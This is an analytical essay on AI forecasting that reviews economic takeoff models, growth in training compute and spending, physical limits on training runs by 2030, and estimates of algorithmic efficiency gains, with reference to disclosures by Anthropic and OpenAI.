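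The economy grows at a matching speed. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which startled the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of forecasts by AI Frontiers, found estimates, including Epoch AI's, of AI's yearly contribution to growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

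The planner invests so much partly because it has perfect foresight. It knows that enough compute would automate all work, and how much is enough, so it will pay a great deal to get there sooner. Real investors know neither, and they keep only part of the benefit of their research because competitors copy it, whereas the planner counts everyone's gains.

Epoch AI built optional settings to test both explanations. In one, the planner allows for the possibility that automation may stall before it reaches every task. Even with this setting, the model can direct over a fifth of yearly output back into AI, according to the *Epoch impact report 2025*. The other setting divides the effect of research spending by eight by default. Epoch AI calls this conservative because it makes research less useful to society as well as less profitable to the company that pays for it.

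Epoch AI concluded that the world may be seriously underinvesting in AI. It also warned that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks until the results look moderate may just be forcing the answer they want. The warning is fair, but the gap between $25 trillion and what investors chose to spend is also evidence of the model's limits. GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it can't represent how real companies compete, borrow and go bankrupt. The $25 trillion failed immediately as a forecast of spending, and is best read as what AI would be worth if the inputs were right and everyone knew it.

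Adding some of the other things GATE omits would make growth faster. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, for instance, although AI might speed up research in every field. Correcting other simplifications would slow growth. GATE ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, does not distinguish mental from physical work, and assumes that data is never scarce.

Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, thought the model handled the use of AI's earnings to build more chip factories well, but found it unclear on AI's contribution to research, such as how AI becomes better at research as training runs grow. GATE treats research as something money buys, so AI speeds it up by making the world richer. AI's ability to do research does not increase how much research each dollar buys. Davidson's model, by contrast, covers automated research in detail but makes only rough assumptions about money.

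### Researchers without enough computers

Both models could overstate how much AI labour speeds up research. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers who share the same chips as before may spend most of their time waiting. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* describes the usual way to represent this, a formula that Davidson and Epoch AI have both used:

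research = (s × E^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, both relative to today. The weight s says how much experiments matter. Suppose it is a half, compute stays fixed and labour becomes unlimited. The speed-up then depends entirely on ρ:

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
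| −0.2 | 32-fold |

Nobody has good data on what ρ would be with millions of automated researchers. A simpler formula, common in growth economics, multiplies powers of the two inputs and has no ceiling. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a model predicts that research accelerates dramatically or soon levels off.

Davidson's reviewer suggested that compute for experiments may be less of a bottleneck because researchers can often judge how a new design will scale from experiments that use a tiny fraction of the largest run's compute. Those experiments may not need to grow as the largest runs do. This works for ideas whose benefits show up in small models. The compute for experiments would also grow in Davidson's model and in GATE, because the supply of chips keeps growing in both.

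### Signs of the loop in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI progress speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

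If AI's help explained the whole doubling, Davidson's formula would imply that AI was doing between 21% and 50% of the research tasks. In his simulations, the pace of software improvement doubles between ten years before full automation and two or three years before it. That comparison can't be used to date full automation, because METR measured how quickly finished models improve, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic buys. But AI is clearly speeding up research well before it can do all the research itself, as Davidson's model requires.

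Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than METR's that AI progress is already speeding itself up, but it shows that a leading developer expects this to happen.

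OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which would also fit a loop of this kind, but a large increase in training compute could explain it just as well.

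## How compute and spending have grown since 2020, and how far they can go

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. The largest known training run of 2025 used almost exactly as much compute as Cotra had forecast and cost about half what she expected. AI companies now spend far more on chips and data centres than any known training run has cost, so over the next few years electricity and chip production are more likely than money to limit the size of a run.

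### The measured rates

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the earlier baseline for costs. Most of the current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | Since 2020 | The five largest language models at each date |
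| Cost of a run, earlier baseline | 2.4-fold | 2016 to 2023 | 41 models, each among the ten largest at its release |
| Cost of a run, 2026 figure | 3.5-fold | Recent years | Frontier models |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 | Average dollar spent on AI chips |
| Length of a run | 1.4-fold | Since 2020 | 38 language models |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Quarterly sales |

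The 90% range for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year, but the rate describes the years up to 2025 better than the period since. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released in July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Developers may have trained a model that large without publishing the figure, or they may have preferred smaller runs. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

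To estimate the cost of a run, Cottier and colleagues start from the price of the hardware and charge the run for the value that the hardware loses in the meantime. They assume that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which gives

cost of hardware for a run ≈ value at the start × length in years × 0.32

Using $100 million of hardware for three months therefore costs about $8 million, plus electricity. This method puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high but grow at almost the same rate. The estimated growth rate rose from 2.4-fold to about threefold when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate.

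According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and the world's total stock had tripled during that year. Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales* that it estimates the stock from company reports and analysts' estimates. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its rated speed with the H100's. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

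### Spending, price and run length

The growth rates for the cost of a run and for FLOP per dollar should multiply to the fivefold growth in training compute:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The growth rates agree, though partly by luck, because they cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper compute accounts for the rest.

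Longer runs are already part of the growth in spending, since a run that lasts twice as long uses up twice as much of the hardware's value. Dividing 3.5 by the 1.4-fold growth in length leaves 2.5-fold growth in the value of the hardware in use at one time:

1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (more hardware) × 1.49 (cheaper compute) ≈ 5.2

The growth in run length will probably end soon. Suppose a developer needs a model by a fixed date and has to choose its chips and methods when training begins. A longer run must start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L achieves

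effective compute ∝ L × e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of threefold for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. Then r is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs will be that long by about May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, compute growth falls from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year. Developers could avoid this by buying chips faster.

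Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual models show how Cotra's forecast turned out:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Grok 4 (2025) | Growth per year | Cotra's forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.2-fold | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost | $2 million | $500 million | 2.9-fold | $1 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 1.4-fold | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Grok 4 cost half as much as Cotra expected for the largest run of 2025, but each dollar bought two and a half times as much compute as she expected, so her errors roughly cancelled out. Some of the difference comes from accounting, because she used rental prices, which would put Grok 4 at about $1 billion. Her 2022 correction made the price forecast worse. It raised her estimate of the compute a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, which implies about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, four times the figure for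 Grok 4.

Others expected billion-dollar runs at about the same time. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend to $1 billion by the start of 2027, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a single run in 2024 would cost close to that. But in July 2026 the highest cost estimated by Epoch AI, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

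The price of compute has fallen unevenly. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the first months of 2026, the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% because demand exceeded supply. A forecast that extends the trend in chip prices will therefore overestimate how much compute a developer can rent during a shortage.

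### Why a trillion dollars of investment does not mean a trillion-dollar run

Companies now invest far more than any known training run has cost. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest data-centre owners is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure was 58% of Anthropic's revenue for the period, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

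Firms have promised to spend much more. In a filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed over $895 billion of future spending, most of it on infrastructure. About $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). In August, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛* (Long Yue 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Information.

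These totals cover many years, many models and many uses besides training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and training, and another $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. The $4.1 billion paid for experiments and failed attempts as well as final training runs. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing one model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. The hardware can also be used for several years, which is why GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as the machines that trained it.

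Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP applies only to the final training run. Training Grok 4 cost about a six-hundredth of that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is about 3% of US GDP and three times her cap. It is fairer to compare this spending with the whole project she imagined, which would spend 1% of GDP a year for five years. The industry already spends more than that each year, but on many competing projects. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips.

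A training run costing $1 billion would use about as much money as Anthropic has recently been spending on compute every nine days. If no developer has paid that much for one, it is probably because they had better uses for the chips, such as experiments or serving customers. Affordable compute, as forecasters define it, therefore depends on both how much money developers have and how much they think a larger run is worth.

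Borrowing may matter more from now on. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and capital spending by five of the largest owners was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in late 2026. Even so, Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

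### Four limits on a run in 2030

Even if money does not stop larger training runs, physical supplies might. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six more years would take them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether electricity, chips, data and delays inside the computer would allow runs that large.

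| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, these needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

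27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

On the supply side, Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. The largest company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one training run. That would give the run 8 GW, which is just enough. One site probably couldn't supply that much, so the company would have to train across several, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. New power stations would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips, but a new transmission line typically takes ten years.

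Such a run would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited mainly by fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processors. Its median projection was that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This excludes the chips that other developers would own and those needed to run existing models.

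The data limit follows from the Chinchilla result. A developer who trains on 20 tokens per parameter, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, uses

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add 400 trillion tokens, which would raise the limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range of estimates is wide because nobody knows how much a model learns from a second of video, or how often developers can usefully repeat the same data. Epoch AI left out AI-written data, which might remove the limit altogether but would roughly double the compute needed.

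Latency limits the size of a training run because a model must finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the network. If a batch takes a tenth of a second, a nine-month run can process about 230 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between machines lowers the limit, and larger batches would raise it.

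Considering all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would be the tightest limit, followed by chips. If compute per dollar improves by 49% a year from Grok 4's level, the run would cost about $27 billion, though buying the machines would cost hundreds of billions. The conclusion is far from certain, because the low end of the estimated range for power allows only a tenth as much compute.

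### Power and chips since 2024

AI companies plan to use far more power than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI had allowed 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030, but OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW for itself by 2030. Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 GW by September. The companies may not get all of this power. Long Yue mentions difficulties with sites, grid connections, permits and parts, and either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX with ninety days' notice.

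Actual capacity is much smaller, though it has grown quickly. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) put the power needed by all AI chips then in Epoch AI's database at over 10 GW. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 6 GW.

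Chip production has grown about as fast as the 2024 study projected. The study's range for the number of chips, combined with its assumption that new chips would get 44% faster each year, implies that the combined computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. The measured rate is 2.5-fold. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, five times the number sold by the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock would reach that size in late 2027. Memory remains a constraint, and its share of the cost of a chip's components has risen from 52% to 63% since early 2024.

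The run would use 20 million H100-equivalents, but the largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has only about 1.5 million. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and at that rate one site would reach 20 million in early 2029. But Meta's Hyperion, which is due to have 3.7 million by January 2028, would be well below that trend. Training across several sites would make up the difference.

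Growth will be harder to sustain once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled each year. At those rates, a developer's share doubles in about two and a half years. Once that share can't rise further, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, as in Davidson's model and *GATE*.

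*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029, so that repeating the growth of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Compute would still increase even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips and newer chips would be better.

### What a slowdown would do to capability forecasts

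*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers run more experiments, but each further improvement is harder to find. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows in proportion to the compute used for experiments. With their estimates for OpenAI,

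growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

where each growth rate is in orders of magnitude a year. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, the horizon grows by 0.53 and doubles about every seven months. If they only double each year, every term is half as large, and the horizon takes fourteen months to double. A slowdown in compute does so much damage because it slows algorithmic progress as well.

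Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

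They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as a power law over about four orders of magnitude. It flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less so after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. This supports the link between compute and horizon, but it does not test the assumption driving the forecast, that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute.

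That assumption rules out a rapid acceleration from AI doing the research, because extra researchers, human or artificial, would have no effect without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute and grow in number 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth in compute reduces the growth in the horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% under the original assumption.

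AIs that do research could change it much more. In the version with labour, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that fast. Copies of an AI could multiply at that rate for a while, especially if each became cheaper to run, but they would compete with experiments for the same chips.

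The dates already look too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, six times the 27-hour time horizon that METR now reports for the best public models. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, as it used to, it would reach a month by mid-2028, around when compute growth starts to slow in OpenAI's forecast.

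## How gains in algorithmic efficiency changed the forecasts

Cotra's largest error was to expect algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, when the most widely used estimate for language models is threefold. Other estimates are higher still, because researchers have measured different things:

| What researchers measured | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to match an image-recognition network of 2012 | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
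| Compute to pretrain a language model to a given level | 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Compute to reach a given capability across many benchmarks | To 2025 | 6-fold |
| Least compute with which anyone has matched an existing model | 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

### From image recognition to language

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she also mentions commercial software for solving mathematical planning problems. Its running time on fixed hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. An older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. For a transformative model, Cotra assumed slower gains of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year.

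Assuming slower algorithmic progress than the AlexNet study measured turned out to be a mistake, because the study already understated progress at the frontier. AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach, and researchers had already found many of the ways to reach it with less compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the apparent rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Frontier developers work on hard tasks, where they can still find large reductions in compute.

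In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year, or by half every seven and a half months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that this estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, including the training that teaches models to reason before they answer.

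In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability instead. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because earlier models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

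To separate better algorithms from larger training runs, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k describes how much extra compute helps and b describes the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement with the old methods, a developer would have had to multiply training compute by

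e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The less extra compute seems to help, the more of the improvement the formula attributes to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues got a higher figure, about ninefold, when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models. The two groups differ because a developer can also build the most capable model by spending more on compute.

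### Catching up with existing models

The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures a different quantity, how quickly the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability falls after some model first reaches it. The analysis combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, it fits a line through the models that successively set a new record for low compute. The median rate of decline is 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels is 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

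Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute. At a sixtyfold yearly gain in training efficiency, a tenfold saving would take about that long. But the newer model, although smaller, reasons at length before it answers and produces so much more text that users need more compute to run it. This offsets part of the compute Alibaba saved in training.

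A commenter objected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look much more efficient. When the analyst removed both models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers may train newer models with these benchmarks in mind.

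The rates for individual score levels, which range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, are also hard to believe. In the data, GPT-4 is the first model to pass each of the four lowest levels, although GPT-3.5 had actually passed at least one of them earlier. The analyst settled on about twentyfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. The commenter agreed that threefold is too low for catching up.

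Algorithmic progress appears slower when estimated from prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to algorithms. This estimate is for running models, and training efficiency may have improved at a different rate.

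Forecasts of when TAI will first be possible should use the rate of efficiency gains at the frontier, because the first developer to reach a new level has no better model to learn from. Later developers know that the goal is possible, and they can train on the first model's output, which is called distillation. The rates of 16-fold to 60-fold are therefore more useful for predicting how soon other developers could afford a transformative model after the first one exists. Threefold or sixfold is a better choice for predicting when the first one will be possible.

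### Gains that grow with scale

Many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, but all these estimates, like Davidson's takeoff model, treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain grows steadily in between, training is about 1.8 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP.

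Suppose that researchers discovered the technique in 2020, when the largest runs used 10²² FLOP, and that developers now use it in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A comparison at today's scale gives a fourfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that gain appeared only because developers bought more compute.

The larger figure is the right one for estimating the crossing date, because compute is growing and the training run that produces TAI will probably be large. The smaller figure is better for modeling a feedback loop in which automated researchers improve algorithms faster than anyone can build chips. A forecaster who applies a rate measured while compute was growing to a period when compute is fixed will overestimate how fast the loop can run.

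Davidson shows how a company could measure both, again with invented numbers. In 2025 it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it uses new methods to train a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the new methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

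He thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. The difference is more likely to matter in comparisons over many years. Ho and colleagues assumed the same gain at every scale. They warn that the compute needed may be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

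### The forecasts with measured growth rates

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's takeoff model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured. Alexander used Crox's work for his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, but they give different totals for the yearly growth in effective compute. Crox compares a measured rate of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold in the original model, and Alexander compares 10.7-fold with 3.6-fold. Separating physical compute from algorithms explains most of the difference:

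| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, according to Crox | 2.0-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Expected, according to Alexander | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Measured, according to Crox | 4-fold to 5-fold | 3-fold | About 12-fold |
| Measured, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The expected figures for physical compute are the totals divided by the gains from algorithms. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.)

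Crox and Alexander agree about algorithms and differ only about physical compute. For past growth in training compute, Crox used Epoch AI's direct estimate, while Alexander multiplied the growth in spending, in FLOP per dollar and in the length of runs. The two methods can give different results. Epoch AI's figures at the time for growth in spending (2.6-fold) and hardware (1.35-fold) multiply to 3.5-fold, but its direct estimate was 4.6-fold. For expected growth, the 2.5-fold figure comes from the default settings of Davidson's online model, while Alexander's 3.6-fold figure is meant to represent both Cotra and Davidson.

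Alexander's figures show how much each error mattered. Cotra's forecast had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3 to a requirement of about 10³⁵. At constant rates, that takes:

| Rates used | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured compute, expected algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Expected compute, measured algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
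| Both as measured | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate for algorithms brings the date forward by nine years, compared with four for compute. This supports Alexander's view that Cotra would have come very close to current forecasts if she had been right about algorithms alone.

Cotra's own median of 2052 is later than any of these dates because she made each trend slow down as it approached a limit.

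Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made a second change as well, and it had a larger effect than the growth rates:

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original online settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

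Crox lowered the requirement by estimating how much AI could already do. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that they represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox therefore put the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

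The 2.5% is a guess. Crox supported it with METR's tests, in which 2024 models matched researchers who had about four hours for a task, but he admitted that the figure was hard to base on data. His other scenarios used 10% and 1%, with different gaps and growth rates, and gave dates of 2026 and 2035. The 2030 date that Alexander quotes is Crox's average. It depends on a much lower requirement and faster growth, so it supports current forecasts less strongly than Alexander suggests.

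Crox also had to explain why algorithms improve threefold a year. In Davidson's model, each doubling of total research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so threefold gains require research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year:

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Companies can't expand their research staff that quickly for long. If the model is right, the threefold rate will last only while compute for experiments grows very fast or AI takes over more of the research.

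His earliest scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, has failed. In his central scenario, AI automates at least 20% of AI research by then, which is consistent with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

When Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that some of the models under 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, and that some were well below that figure. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

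Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, wrote that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also suspected that one of the smaller Claude models had been trained partly using Mythos. If so, the smaller model's FLOP count leaves out much of the compute needed to produce it, and a developer without a model like Mythos could not train it with as little compute.

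Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A Claude model of 2026 that outperforms it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore more than five times as efficient. That gain is faster than the threefold yearly rate, but some of it may come from differences between the companies rather than from a year of progress. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he doesn't have their data.

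McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers, a tenth of the figure it supported before.

The pretraining losses that OpenAI disclosed give a different impression of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend in which loss fell by only 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

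Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model. Efficiency estimates based on loss would have missed most of this progress.

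Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

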